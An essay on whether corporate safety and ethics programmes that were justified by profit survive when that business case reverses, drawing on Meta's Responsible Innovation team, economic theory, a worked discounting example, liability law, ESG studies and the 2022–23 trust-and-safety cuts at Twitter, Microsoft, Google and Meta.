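# What happens to safety commitments justified as profitable when the business case reverses

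## What a business case for safety is

A business case is an argument that a programme earns or saves a firm more than it costs. Companies often use one to defend their spending on safety, ethics and environmental protection. They point out that safer products bring fewer lawsuits, and that customers and good staff prefer a firm they trust. Social media companies have made a business case for screening new products for harm, large manufacturers and airlines for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, and AI labs for testing their models before release. But costs and markets change, so a programme that pays for itself one year may not do so the next.

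### The Responsible Innovation team at Meta

In 2018 Margaret Stewart, a vice president of product design at Facebook (now Meta), set up a Responsible Innovation team to look for harms in products before launch. Facebook was then in trouble over Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that had allegedly misused the data of millions of its users. *After Facebook and Twitter layoffs, dozens of companies* (Vanham, Meyer and Murray, 2022) traces the first such teams at technology firms to that scandal and to the record $5 billion fine the US Federal Trade Commission later imposed. The team was growing in size and importance by the time Facebook hired Zvika Krieger from the World Economic Forum to direct it, amid what Axios' *Scoop* (2020) described as growing regulatory scrutiny.

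The team's leaders had a business case for its work. In *Able, allowed, should*, Stewart, writing as Margaret S. (2018), told designers that innovation, profit and social good only seem to compete, and that they "realign" in the long view. A year later, Stewart told a design conference that doing things people found valuable was in Facebook's long-term interest, as Nusca reported in *Facebook Exec* (2019). Krieger made a more practical case to colleagues who feared delay, saying in Axios' *Facebook's new plan to nip product misuse in the bud* (2021) that thinking about harms early "often saves them time down the road". Stewart's best-known defence of the team, *Breadth & depth* (2021), hardly mentioned money and argued instead that the power of Facebook's tools brought a duty to prevent harm.

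That was in June 2021. In September 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had disbanded the team, which had about two dozen members. Reporting the decision in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, Taylor (2022) noted that in July Meta had reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and that its shares had lost more than half their value since January. Krieger, who no longer ran the team, also gave Vanham and colleagues a financial explanation: "Once the belt gets tightened, there's a higher bar." Meta gave a different one. According to IT World Canada, a spokesperson said the company remained committed to the team's goals but could spend the resources better on issue-specific teams, and most of the members stayed on in other jobs. This may be partly true. Stewart had compared the central team to a general practitioner who refers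 patients to specialists, and Meta kept the issue-specific teams that filled the specialist role.

The business case for safety is easier to describe if we separate four things that people tend to confuse. The justification is the reason the firm gives, and the pledge is its public promise. The programme is the staff, money and procedures that carry out the promise. The outcome is whether fewer members of the public come to harm.

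A firm can change its safety pledge, the programme behind it or the business case for it without changing the other two. Meta ended the programme, at least as a central team, but kept the pledge. In August 2026 its website still listed responsible innovation principles for its headsets and glasses, under the heading *Innovative by nature. Responsible by design*. The website also included the business case, that "over the long term, business value stems from putting people first". A firm can also keep a programme but stop talking about it, for instance when the subject has become a political liability.

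The outcome is the hardest of the four to see. Neowin's *Facebook dismantles its ‘Responsible Innovation' team, but will remain 'safe and ethical'* repeats the Journal's report that the team helped decide not to let people on Facebook's dating service filter matches by race. Users whom such a filter would have hidden benefited from that decision but had no way of knowing it. Similarly, nobody outside Meta can easily tell which bad features the team would have stopped after 2022, or whether the remaining specialists stopped them instead.

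### Profit and duty as reasons

Stewart and Krieger used two kinds of reason together. The economist Milton Friedman had separated them half a century earlier, in an essay that set out to discredit one of them. Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, argued that a corporate executive works for the owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". If "social responsibility" means anything, it must mean acting against the owners' interest in some way, such as spending more on pollution control than the law requires and than is good for the corporation. An executive who does this spends other people's money, in effect taxing shareholders, customers or staff and then deciding alone how to use the proceeds, which is a government's job. Friedman also doubted that an executive could continue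 doing this for long, because shareholders could fire the executive, and customers and employees could leave for firms "less scrupulous in exercising their social responsibilities".

On this definition, a programme with a sound business case has nothing to do with social responsibility. A big employer that pays for amenities in a small town because they attract workers and reduce pilferage is acting in its own interest. It may call the spending socially responsible, but Friedman thought companies often used that label as a "cloak" for decisions they had made on other grounds. He attacked the moral argument that a firm should run the programme because it is right, even at some loss. He accepted that argument for proprietors who spend their own money and for bodies, such as hospitals, founded for purposes other than profit.

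Friedman did not discuss programmes that were once profitable but no longer are, but his reasoning implies that the manager of an ordinary corporation should close them unless law or ethical custom requires them. He did not settle how much ethical custom requires. The essay's last sentence mentions only open competition "without deception or fraud", which would let a firm drop most safety work that no statute requires.

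In *Creating Shared Value*, Porter and Kramer (2011) disputed the assumption that social good usually costs the firm something. They defined shared value as practices that make a company more competitive while improving economic and social conditions where it operates. Economists use the term externalities for harms that fall on people outside the firm and so do not appear in its accounts, but Porter and Kramer argued that many of these harms come back to the firm as costs. Wasteful packaging is one of their examples. In 2009 Walmart reduced its packaging and rerouted its trucks, which cut 100 million miles from its delivery routes and saved $200 million. By their figures, Johnson & Johnson got back $2.71 for every dollar it spent on employee wellness between 2002 and 2008.

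They concluded from this that ordinary corporate responsibility programmes are "hard to justify and maintain over the long run" because such programmes serve mainly the firm's reputation. In their view, a company gains most and can "sustain its commitment over time" when the social benefit is close to its core business.

The examples support that conclusion less well than they support the claim that good works can save money. Walmart and Johnson & Johnson were saving money when Porter and Kramer wrote, so neither case shows what a company does after the savings end. Porter and Kramer's account of shared value also assumes that a firm already obeys the law and mitigates the harm it causes. Mitigating harm is most of what a safety programme does, so applying their theory to safety assumes the behaviour in question. They concede that shared value cannot solve every social problem, and that some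 companies will keep profiting at society's expense.

The political scientist David Vogel had been more doubtful six years earlier. In *The Revival of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Market for Virtue*, his central claim is that such responsibility "is sustainable only if virtue pays off". He thought that some managers sincerely wanted to do good, and that pressure from campaigners had improved how firms treated workers and the environment, but that competition limits what such managers can do. The business case holds "for some firms in some areas under some circumstances", mostly for brands that sell themselves on virtue and for famous global companies that activists have singled out. Most firms fit neither description, and even for those that do, responsibility usually pays only while its costs stay modest. The market also has plenty of room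 for less responsible competitors.

For the famous companies, campaigners largely created the business case by threatening boycotts and bad publicity. So it seems the case can disappear once the pressure eases, even if the programme does as much good as before. Facebook in 2018 was highly visible and under heavy attack, so by Vogel's account its reasons for self-restraint should have been unusually strong, but they sustained the team for about four years.

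### How a business case reverses

The business case for a safety programme reverses when the firm comes to expect the programme to cost more than it brings in. Much of the return on safety work comes from preventing lawsuits, scandals and accidents, and managers have to guess how much that is worth. The case can therefore reverse because managers lower their estimate, even if the programme has not changed.

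One common reason the business case for safety weakens is that capital becomes more expensive. A safety team has to be paid now but prevents problems years later, so when interest rises or the share price falls, a firm has more urgent uses for the money. This seems to be what happened at Meta in 2022. Demand can also weaken if customers stop preferring the more careful firm or advertisers stop minding what appears next to their ads. Political change affects the penalties a firm expects. Facebook enlarged its safety team while regulators were threatening to act, and a company that no longer fears a fine gains less by avoiding the conduct that would lead to one. The business case can also weaken when rivals don't spend on safety, because a firm may accept an expense that its whole industry shares but refuse to bear it alone. Friedman had this situation in mind when he warned that customers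 and staff could leave.

The business case for a pledge with a deadline can reverse without any outside shock. Announcing a distant emissions target costs very little. The firm then tends to make the cheap cuts early and is left with the expensive ones as the deadline approaches. In *Emission Impossible*, a report for the business research group The Conference Board, Jones found that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and Jones judged many of these targets to be at risk.

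A firm that wants to retreat has several ways of doing it:

- Cancellation: it closes the programme or withdraws the pledge.
- Delay: it keeps the promise and moves the date.
- Narrower scope: it applies the promise to fewer products, places or risks.
- A new condition: it will keep the promise only if something else happens, for example only if rivals do the same (a competitor-contingent commitment).
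- Silent lapse: it stops mentioning the promise and announces nothing.

Silent lapse may be one of the most common cases. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 firms whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Of these, 88 firms (9%) missed the target, and for another 320 (31%) the target disappeared. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) describes how the Finnish airline Finnair didn't mention its 2020 target in that year's financial statements. Finnair instead offered two new targets, to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045, which makes this both a lapse and a delay.

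The press covered only three of the 88 firms that missed their commitments, and the researchers found no significant stock market response. This is a problem for the view that reputation holds firms to their word, because people have to notice a broken promise before they can lose trust in the firm.

### Three answers

Porter and Kramer argue that a commitment justified by profit is durable, because a firm that breaks it damages its own interests and so needs no outsider to enforce it. Hemant Taneja, the chief executive of the venture capital firm General Catalyst, applied this view to the cuts at Meta and Twitter in an interview with Vanham and colleagues. He said the big platforms had added responsibility late and in reaction to events, whereas companies with a social benefit built into the business model "don't have to choose between impact and return". Taneja drew his examples from his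 own portfolio, so he had a stake in the claim.

The opposite answer is that commitments justified by profit are fragile, because they end when the profit does. Vogel is the natural source for this view. People who hold it sometimes add that making the business case can weaken a programme before profits fall, because managers who have spent years defending it by its returns may have no other defence ready when the returns disappear.

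Both positions assume that firms follow profit. They disagree about how often profit and safety diverge in the cases that matter, and about whether a moral justification would have lasted any longer. The second question is harder to settle because it requires a comparison with programmes that faced the same financial pressure but were justified differently.

Another possibility is that the stated reason matters little, and that law, ownership and exit costs determine whether a firm keeps its commitment. Exit costs are what a firm suffers for dropping a commitment, such as fines, lawsuits, staff departures or lost trust. Friedman's remark about the cloak lends some support to this view. If companies choose their public reasons for the goodwill they bring, those reasons, whether moral or financial, are a poor guide to what the companies will do under strain.

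Meta's team fits all three answers to some degree. Meta cut it when money was short, as Vogel would predict. But Krieger noted that Meta still had thousands of people working on privacy, hate speech and misinformation, because "no one wants to be on a platform with toxic speech", and a believer in shared value can fairly say that the work with the clearest business case survived. A regulator had also fined Meta $5 billion over privacy, whereas no law required it to employ a general ethics team. Stewart's moral argument of June 2021 did not save the team either. The main visible loss to Meta from cutting the team was Stewart, who left later in 2022 and, as Paul reported for Reuters, wrote of being "sad" about the reorganisation.

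## When a profit-seeking firm keeps or drops a safety programme

A firm that cares only about profit keeps a safety programme as long as it is worth more than it costs. Managers add up what the programme saves or earns over the year through avoided losses and penalties, loyal customers and easier hiring, and compare the total with the cost.

If the total falls short, the firm may still keep the programme because of the exit cost. It pays the exit cost once, whereas the shortfall comes back every year, so managers need to put the two in the same unit. The usual method is to divide the yearly shortfall by the firm's discount rate, which is roughly the return it could earn by putting the money elsewhere. At a rate of 10%, $30 million invested elsewhere would earn $3 million a year, so a permanent loss of $3 million a year is as bad as losing $30 million today. The firm closes the programme if

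yearly shortfall ÷ discount rate > exit cost

### A worked example

Suppose a company's safety programme costs $50 million a year and yields $62 million in benefits: $32 million in avoided losses, $25 million from customers who prefer a careful firm, and $5 million from easier hiring. The company gains $12 million a year, so it can justify the programme on financial grounds alone.

Then customers lose interest in safety, and the $25 million falls to $10 million. The programme prevents as many accidents as before, but it now brings in $47 million and loses $3 million a year. If the company expects this to last, the losses are worth $30 million at a 10% discount rate, so it would drop the programme even if doing so cost $20 million in departing staff and lost trust. It would keep the programme if a law meant it could expect to pay $5 million a year in fines for not having one, because avoiding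 the fines raises the total to $52 million. A small recurring penalty can therefore do more to keep a programme going than a large one-off penalty, since an exit cost of $20 million is equivalent to only $2 million a year.

Now suppose the board thinks the programme is right and would accept a loss of up to $10 million a year to keep it. With a shortfall of $3 million, the programme survives even without the fines. But if managers also lower their estimate of the avoided losses from $32 million to $20 million, the shortfall grows to $15 million. The board will bear $10 million of it, but the remaining $5 million a year is worth $50 million, which is more than the exit cost, so the company closes the programme.

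| Situation | Yearly value ($m) | Surplus or shortfall ($m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original programme | 62 | +12 | Keep |
| Customer value falls to 10; exit cost of 20 | 47 | −3 | Drop |
| Customer value falls to 10; expected fine of 5 a year | 52 | +2 | Keep |
| Customer value falls to 10; board accepts a loss of 10 a year | 47 | −3 | Keep |
| Customer value falls to 10 and avoided losses to 20; board accepts a loss of 10 a year; exit cost of 20 | 35 | −15 | Drop |

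On this account, the reason a company gives for a programme affects how long the programme lasts only if it changes one of these numbers. A company that has called the programme a duty may lose more trust by closing it, or may have hired people who would resign if it closed, and both raise the exit cost. Directors who have heard only about returns may tolerate a smaller loss than they once did, an effect that researchers call crowding out. But a moral justification changes none of the numbers if it comes from a board that would accept no loss. Some directors would object to the calculation itself because they believe a duty has no price. The calculation treats their tolerance for losses as unlimited, and Friedman doubted that shareholders would leave such directors in charge for long.

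The example assumes that customers never come back. If the company expected them back after three years, the three shortfalls together would be worth about $7.5 million, well below the $20 million exit cost, so it would keep the programme. The same exit cost would save the programme in any slump that managers expected to last less than about eleven years. The decision therefore depends heavily on a forecast of demand, and nobody can show at the time that a pessimistic forecast is wrong.

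A high discount rate can favour keeping a programme that loses a little every year, because it reduces the present value of future losses. At 15%, the permanent shortfall of $3 million a year would be worth only $20 million today, no more than the exit cost. But a high rate counts against programmes whose benefits arrive late, as those of safety work mostly do. If the original $62 million arrived five years after the company had spent the $50 million, it would be worth about $51 million at a rate of 4%, just enough to cover the spending. At 10% it would be worth less than $39 million.

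### Meta's figures on scam advertising

Companies rarely let outsiders see calculations like these. In late 2025, Reuters described one from internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising on Facebook and Instagram. According to the articles in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads, but was earning $3.5 billion every six months from the ones with higher legal risk alone. Staff noted in November 2024 that this revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators, and that the company's leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to take action. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, denied that this was company policy and said the documents gave a selective view. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

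The main cost here was lost revenue rather than salaries. Meta loses the revenue from each scam ad it removes, so a more effective programme costs more. In the first half of 2025, managers told the team vetting suspicious advertisers not to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue. Fortune (2025) described this figure, about $135 million, as the most Meta was willing to forgo. Stone said it came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

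The clearest case Horwitz and Tham found was in China, where Meta sold more than $18 billion of advertising in 2024. Meta estimated that about 19% of that came from scams, illegal gambling and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. On sales of $18 billion, that ten-point fall is worth roughly $1.8 billion a year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by the middle of 2025 the share had climbed back to about 16%. Stone said Meta had always intended the team to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had not ordered its closure. If the Reuters account is right, though, the programme was working when Meta closed it, and part of its cost was the revenue Meta lost from the banned advertising it removed.

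The money that users lost to the scammers is an externality, which Meta counts only if it leads to fines or drives away users and advertisers. This affected which victims got help first. In 2022 Meta told staff to concentrate on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because those scams might upset public figures and advertisers and so reduce revenue.

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion to set up and up to 4.8% of revenue, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. On 2024 revenue of about $160 billion, 4.8% is nearly $8 billion, which is more than Meta earned from the scam ads it considered high risk. Those ads brought in as much as $7 billion a year, according to a Reuters report in the insurance publication Carrier Management (2025). Verification could save Meta money if a law made it liable for users' scam losses, but only if verification prevented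 payments larger than its cost.

### Rare disasters in annual budgets

Meta could count its revenue from scam ads, but for many safety programmes the largest item in the business case is a disaster that has not happened. Suppose a company runs a 1% risk each year of an accident that would cost it $5 billion, and a programme would prevent it. The expected loss is $50 million a year, so the programme is worth up to that much to the company. Yet even without the programme, the company has about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of going ten years without an accident. If it pays the full $50 million a year, it will have spent $500 million by the end of the decade without being able to point to an accident the programme prevented. A chief executive who closes the programme and leaves five years later saves the company $250 million and has about a 95% chance of leaving before an accident happens.

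Years without accidents are poor evidence that a safety programme is unnecessary. While the programme runs, managers would see no accidents whether it was preventing them or there had never been any danger. Ten accident-free years without a programme are only slightly better evidence. A manager who initially thought the yearly risk of an accident was equally likely to be 1% or zero should still think there is about a 47% chance that it is 1%. But when a firm runs a programme for ten years without an accident, its budgets show ten years of costs and no return, and managers need some discipline to see that as success.

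The worked example has the same weakness. Its $32 million of avoided losses could represent a 0.64% yearly chance of a $5 billion accident. The revision to $20 million, which ended the programme despite the board's goodwill, would then reflect only a lower estimate of that chance, 0.4%. A company without a programme would have a 94% chance of going ten years without such an accident if the yearly risk were 0.64%, and a 96% chance if it were 0.4%, so it could hardly tell from its own record which estimate was correct.

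Share prices offer a partial check, because ordinary corporate scandals are common enough for researchers to measure their cost. Research summarised by the investment firm Mirova found a median loss of around $76 million in market value after news of a company's bad conduct. A programme that costs $50 million a year would have to prevent about two such events every three years to pay for itself this way alone. The same research found that prices fell slightly on news of good conduct, so investors apparently treated it as an expense. However, the median is no guide to the losses from a $5 billion accident, and the most valuable safety programmes may be those that prevent events too rare to appear in such data.

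### Harm larger than the firm

A business case also leaves out harm that the company could never pay for. Lawyers call someone who cannot pay what a court orders "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this weakens the incentive to be careful. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings liability of $100,000 like one that brings liability of $30,000, because either would take everything. The same applies to companies. If an activity has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm, the expected cost to society is $100 million a year. A firm worth $1 billion can lose only what it has, so its own expected cost is $1 million a year.

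In Shavell's model, an injurer chooses a level of care *x*, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *L*. The best level for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, *x + p(x)L*. A risk-neutral injurer whose assets *y* are less than *L* minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, and so takes too little care, or none at all if *y* is small enough.

Suppose the firm worth $1 billion could halve its 0.1% risk by spending $10 million a year. That would save society $50 million a year in expected harm but save the firm only $500,000, so a firm guided only by profit would refuse. The board in the earlier example, which would accept a loss of $10 million a year on moral grounds, would approve the spending, because the net loss would be $9.5 million. A moral justification may matter most for programmes like this one, which never had a business case.

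Shavell found the problem less pronounced under a negligence rule than under strict liability, because a firm that takes proper care is not liable under negligence, whereas under strict liability it pays for any harm it causes and care only makes payment less likely. If courts counted the $10 million measure as proper care, adopting it would save the firm its whole expected liability of $1 million instead of half, but the firm would still refuse to spend ten times what it saved.

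Limited assets also affect whether a firm takes up a dangerous activity at all. In Shavell's example, an electricity company might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of losses because it has only $100 million to lose. Limited assets also compound the problem with rare disasters. A business case includes losses only up to what the firm is worth, so beyond that point it includes a smaller share of a larger disaster. If the company that faced a 1% chance of a $5 billion liability were worth $1 billion, the programme would be worth $10 million a year to it instead of $50 million.

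Firms have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses the victims would otherwise have borne. A legal requirement to insure would make the firm pay for the full expected harm, but it would encourage care only if the insurer could see how careful the firm was and adjust the premium. Otherwise the firm might take less care than before, because its own assets would no longer be at risk. Shavell (2005) reached the same conclusion in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solution to the Judgment-Proof Problem*. A minimum asset requirement has a different drawback. Shavell's earlier article described a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude some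 operators who could have paid for the expected harm.

### Whether responsibility pays on average

Because one firm's estimates are so uncertain, people who make the business case often turn to studies of many firms, which typically compare a rating of each firm's environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct with its profits or share returns. Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh (2009), in *Does It Pay to Be Good... And Does It Matter?*, combined 251 studies and found a small average correlation of 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both measures follow a bell curve, a firm in the more responsible half has about a 54% chance of being in the more profitable half. The relationship was markedly stronger only in studies of firms whose misdeeds had become public, which fits the evidence from share prices.

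Later reviews disagree about whether even this much is real. IR Impact's *Largest-ever analysis of ESG investment studies sees 'well-founded' relation to profit* reports that a survey of more than 2,200 studies found the business case for ESG investing "empirically very well-founded". A recent meta-analysis, *Demystifying the impact of moderators in the corporate sustainability performance and firm performance relationship* (2026), drew 152 results from 82 studies and also found a positive link. In its data, responsible conduct came before better financial results, but not the reverse. It found no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive findings. A Charles University thesis, *How Does ESG Performance Affect Earnings?*, covered 44 studies of US and European firms and, after correcting for publication bias, found an extremely small average link between ESG performance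 and return on assets.

Some of the disagreement may reflect where researchers publish. Orlitzky found in *Institutional Logics in the Study of Organizations* (2015) that the average correlation in economics, finance and accounting journals was only about half as large as in journals on social issues in management.

A more specific theory is that responsibility pays only where it bears on a firm's main business, as Porter and Kramer would expect. Khan, Serafeim and Yoon (2016), in *Corporate Sustainability*, tested this using the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board's lists of issues that are "material" in each industry, meaning likely to affect a company's finances. Firms with good ratings on material issues had significantly higher share returns than firms with poor ratings on them, but there was no significant difference for immaterial issues. The top fifth of firms on material issues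 had returns three to six percentage points higher, according to Institutional Investor's *ESG and Alpha*, and the investment professionals interviewed for it cited this study more than any other.

Berchicci and King (2022), in *Corporate Sustainability: A Model Uncertainty Analysis of Materiality*, reproduced the original estimate but concluded that it was a statistical artifact. King explained the problem in the Institutional Investor article, which he co-wrote. In any given year, about three-quarters of the firms had no change in their material scores, so it was hard to identify the ones that were improving. The original researchers had rescaled the scores with a regression, which tended to rate firms in the dirtiest industries as more sustainable. When Berchicci and King corrected for this, the link with returns disappeared. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* gives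 a milder version of their conclusion, describing the link as weaker and more complicated than earlier work had suggested. King (2024), in *Do Sustainable Companies Have Better Financial Performance?*, re-examined another influential study, by Eccles, Ioannou and Serafeim, and judged its evidence too weak to support its financial claims.

Even a reliable average would not be enough for a firm to decide what to do in a given year. A firm considering closing a programme needs to know how its own profits would change if it closed the programme and changed nothing else. The studies mostly compare firms that differ in many other ways. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Material ESG Alpha* points out that companies whose material scores improve tend to be larger, slower-growing and more profitable for their sector. Their financial strength might therefore explain both the better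 scores and the later returns. ESG ratings also combine many policies, of which a safety team may be a very small part.

Data comparing firms' profits have the same gaps as a firm's annual budget. In a sample with few disasters, careless firms can look as profitable as careful ones because they have saved the cost of care and have not yet had a disaster. Harm beyond what a firm's assets can cover, or that the law never makes the firm pay for, does not reduce its profits.

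An average also mixes good years with bad ones. The programme in the worked example brought in $62 million in the year before customers lost interest and $47 million in the year after. It averaged $54.5 million a year against a yearly cost of $50 million, so a researcher would correctly record that it was profitable over the two years, even though the company would now lose $3 million a year by keeping it.

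## Trust-and-safety and ethics cuts at technology companies

Between the autumn of 2022 and the spring of 2023, several large technology companies cut safety staff. Most of them worked in trust and safety, the teams that write and enforce a platform's rules against abuse, fraud and dangerous content. Others belonged to small ethics teams that advised product designers. The same companies were also laying off tens of thousands of other employees, so comparing the cuts gives a rough test of whether managers treated safety work as more expendable than other work.

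### Why platforms built the teams

Most of these teams date from the years after the 2016 US presidential election, when platforms came under scrutiny for their effects on users and politics. Duffy (2023), in *‘It’s an especially bad time’*, describes how companies hired specialists in election safety, misinformation and extremism, and some added ethical AI teams and oversight groups. US law required little of this, and the companies did it largely because they needed the goodwill of advertisers, politicians, journalists and their own staff.

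Advertisers had the most direct influence over technology companies. Twitter got around 90% of its revenue from advertising, according to Social Media Today, and brands dislike their ads appearing beside abuse. In July 2020, more than 1,000 companies paused their advertising on Facebook as part of the Stop Hate for Profit campaign. Politicians also threatened new rules, and a visible safety team was some evidence that a company didn't need them. Companies also had to consider their employees. After Google fired the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020, several more leaders left her department and the company lost credibility on the subject, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

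By early 2023 these returns looked smaller than managers had hoped. Most of the rules hadn't been adopted, at least in the United States, and the criticism hadn't stopped. Katie Harbath, a former public policy director at Facebook, told Duffy that there comes a point when Mark Zuckerberg and other chief executives ask "is this worth the investment?" Criticism might have been much worse without the teams, but no executive could observe that.

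### What changed in 2022

Money became tighter at about the same time. US technology job postings on Indeed peaked in early 2022 at more than double their pre-pandemic level, then fell steeply as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025). Companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Sandra Sucher of Harvard Business School told Fortune (2023) that "no responsible company adds 86% headcount over a period of two years".

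In October 2022, Meta and Amazon reported disappointing quarterly results. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital owned Meta shares, published an open letter that month asking the company to cut its spending on staff by at least a fifth. Meta eliminated 11,000 jobs in November and announced 10,000 more cuts in March, as Silberling (2023) reported in *Job listing platform Indeed lays off 2,200 employees*. Zuckerberg called 2023 the company's "year of efficiency".

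Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 for $44 billion, partly with almost $13 billion of debt that cost around $1.5 billion a year in interest, according to Wagner (2023), in *Twitter cuts workers addressing hate speech and trust and safety*. In early November, Musk said Twitter was losing $4 million a day. Interest on the new debt alone came to about $4.1 million a day, enough to account for the whole loss.

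Musk later told the BBC that Twitter had faced a "$3 billion negative cash flow situation" and that the layoffs were "not a caring-uncaring situation", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk says Twitter has shed more than 6,000 employees*. The shortage of money was real, but Hetzner (2023), in *Elon Musk defends jobs bloodbath at Twitter*, blamed Musk for much of it because he had taken on debt and scared away advertisers.

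### Twitter before and after

In early November 2022, Twitter dismissed about half of its employees but only 15% of its trust and safety team, according to a post by the team's head, Yoel Roth, covered in *Twitter exec says 50% employees lost jobs following acquisition* (Dang, 2022). The company later went further, dismissing a large number of contractors in mid-November and disbanding its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers, in December.

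In January Twitter cut at least a dozen more people in Dublin and Singapore, including the head of site integrity for the Asia-Pacific region. Ella Irwin, who had replaced Roth, told Wagner that some of the eliminated roles did not have enough "volume" to justify keeping them, and that the company had added staff to handle appeals.

The most useful count comes from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, which can legally require platforms to provide information. Its *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) gives X Corp.'s own figures for the day before Musk's takeover and seven months later.

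| Twitter staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-and-safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Trust-and-safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Content moderators employed by Twitter | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Content moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

These figures need careful reading because the regulator found that X's answers did not comply with its notice, although X supplied some of the missing information later. The categories are also inconsistent. X counted 111 trust-and-safety staff but more than 2,000 moderators for the Asia-Pacific region, so the trust-and-safety figure there cannot include the moderators. It isn't clear whether the worldwide figure does.

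The figure for contract moderators is also hard to reconcile with press reports from the time. In November, Fortune (2022) repeated an estimate by Casey Newton of Platformer that Twitter had dismissed about 4,400 of its 5,500 contractors. That would have left 1,100, yet X reported more than twice as many contract moderators the following May. Twitter may have rehired some, or Newton's total may have left out people employed through outside vendors. Either way, Twitter seems to have kept more of its moderators than those reports implied.

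Musk said in April 2023 that Twitter had about 1,500 employees, down from "just under 8,000" (CTV News, *Musk says Twitter is roughly breaking even, has 1,500 employees*). That is a fall of 81%. Safety engineers and public policy staff were therefore cut at about the same rate as the company as a whole, and moderators at a lower rate, so by this measure Musk did not single out safety.

It is a generous measure, though. A company with fewer engineers can sell fewer products, but the amount of abuse on a platform depends on how many people use it, and Twitter did not lose 80% of its users. Losing most of the safety engineers also matters more when moderation relies heavily on software. X told the regulator that it had no automated tools to detect hateful conduct in direct messages. It had identified 18 such messages in 16 months, all through user reports.

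### Microsoft, Google, Twitch and Meta

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, which had about 30 members in 2020, helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. Microsoft reduced the team to about seven in October 2022, mostly by transferring people, and eliminated it on 6 March 2023. The company was laying off 10,000 people at the time, but that was less than 5% of its workforce.

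Microsoft probably cut the team more for speed than to save salaries. According to Platformer, which obtained audio of a meeting after the October reorganisation, the vice president John Montgomery told the team that Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider, and he said the pressures remained the same. Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. At that rate, if the team delayed a one-point gain by a week, Microsoft would lose about $38 million in revenue, many times what seven people could have cost in a week.

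The team had tried to make a business case. In a memo about Bing Image Creator, a tool that generates pictures from text, it warned that artists' complaints could damage Microsoft's brand. The team suggested blocking prompts that used living artists' names and creating a marketplace for artists' work. Employees said Microsoft did neither, while Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. If the employees are right, appealing to the company's interest did not help much when it conflicted with a larger commercial interest.

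Google cut Jigsaw, a unit that builds moderation tools and studies threats to open societies, by at least a third, according to an NBC News report reprinted by Recruiting News Network as *Tech layoffs shrink trust and safety teams*. Google's parent, Alphabet, had just announced 12,000 layoffs, about 6% of its staff. Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming platform, laid off some people working on responsible AI and safety while Amazon was cutting 27,000 jobs in two rounds. Without a count of the safety jobs, we cannot tell whether Twitch cut them more heavily than other jobs.

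Meta's cuts are the hardest to judge because the company is so large. Its November layoffs cut 13% of the workforce, which implies about 85,000 employees beforehand, so the 21,000 jobs cut over the two rounds were roughly a quarter of the total. In KQED's *With mass social media layoffs researchers warn of rise in hate speech*, a Meta spokesperson declined to say how many of those laid off had worked on trust and safety, but said over 40,000 people still worked on safety and security. Losing several hundred specialists would barely change that total. Zuckerberg said he wanted "a more optimal ratio of engineers to other roles", which put policy and ethics staff at more risk than programmers. He also promised that Meta would continue to meet "all our critical and legal obligations".

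### Whether companies singled out safety

News stories can exaggerate cuts to safety and ethics teams because reporters cover the closure of an ethics team but rarely the hiring of two safety specialists in a product group. Percentage changes also mean little for a team of seven. Job-posting data avoid some of these problems because they aren't selected for news value.

Indeed told NBC that job postings with "trust and safety" in the title were 70% lower in January 2023 than a year earlier. Technology hiring was falling generally, as NBC acknowledged. For comparison, Fortune (2022) reported that postings for software developers, the worst-hit profession, fell nearly 30% between December 2021 and October 2022. The periods don't match exactly, and developer postings kept falling after October.

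Trust-and-safety postings fell by about as much in one year as technology postings overall did in more than three. Technology postings on Indeed peaked at more than twice their February 2020 level. By July 2025 they were 36% below the February 2020 level, a fall of at least 68% from the peak.

This is the best evidence that companies lost interest in safety work specifically. But trust and safety is a small category, and a few large employers do much of the hiring. Postings also measure plans to recruit, so a hiring freeze can push them close to zero while the existing team stays the same size. A company that had finished building its team would also post fewer jobs.

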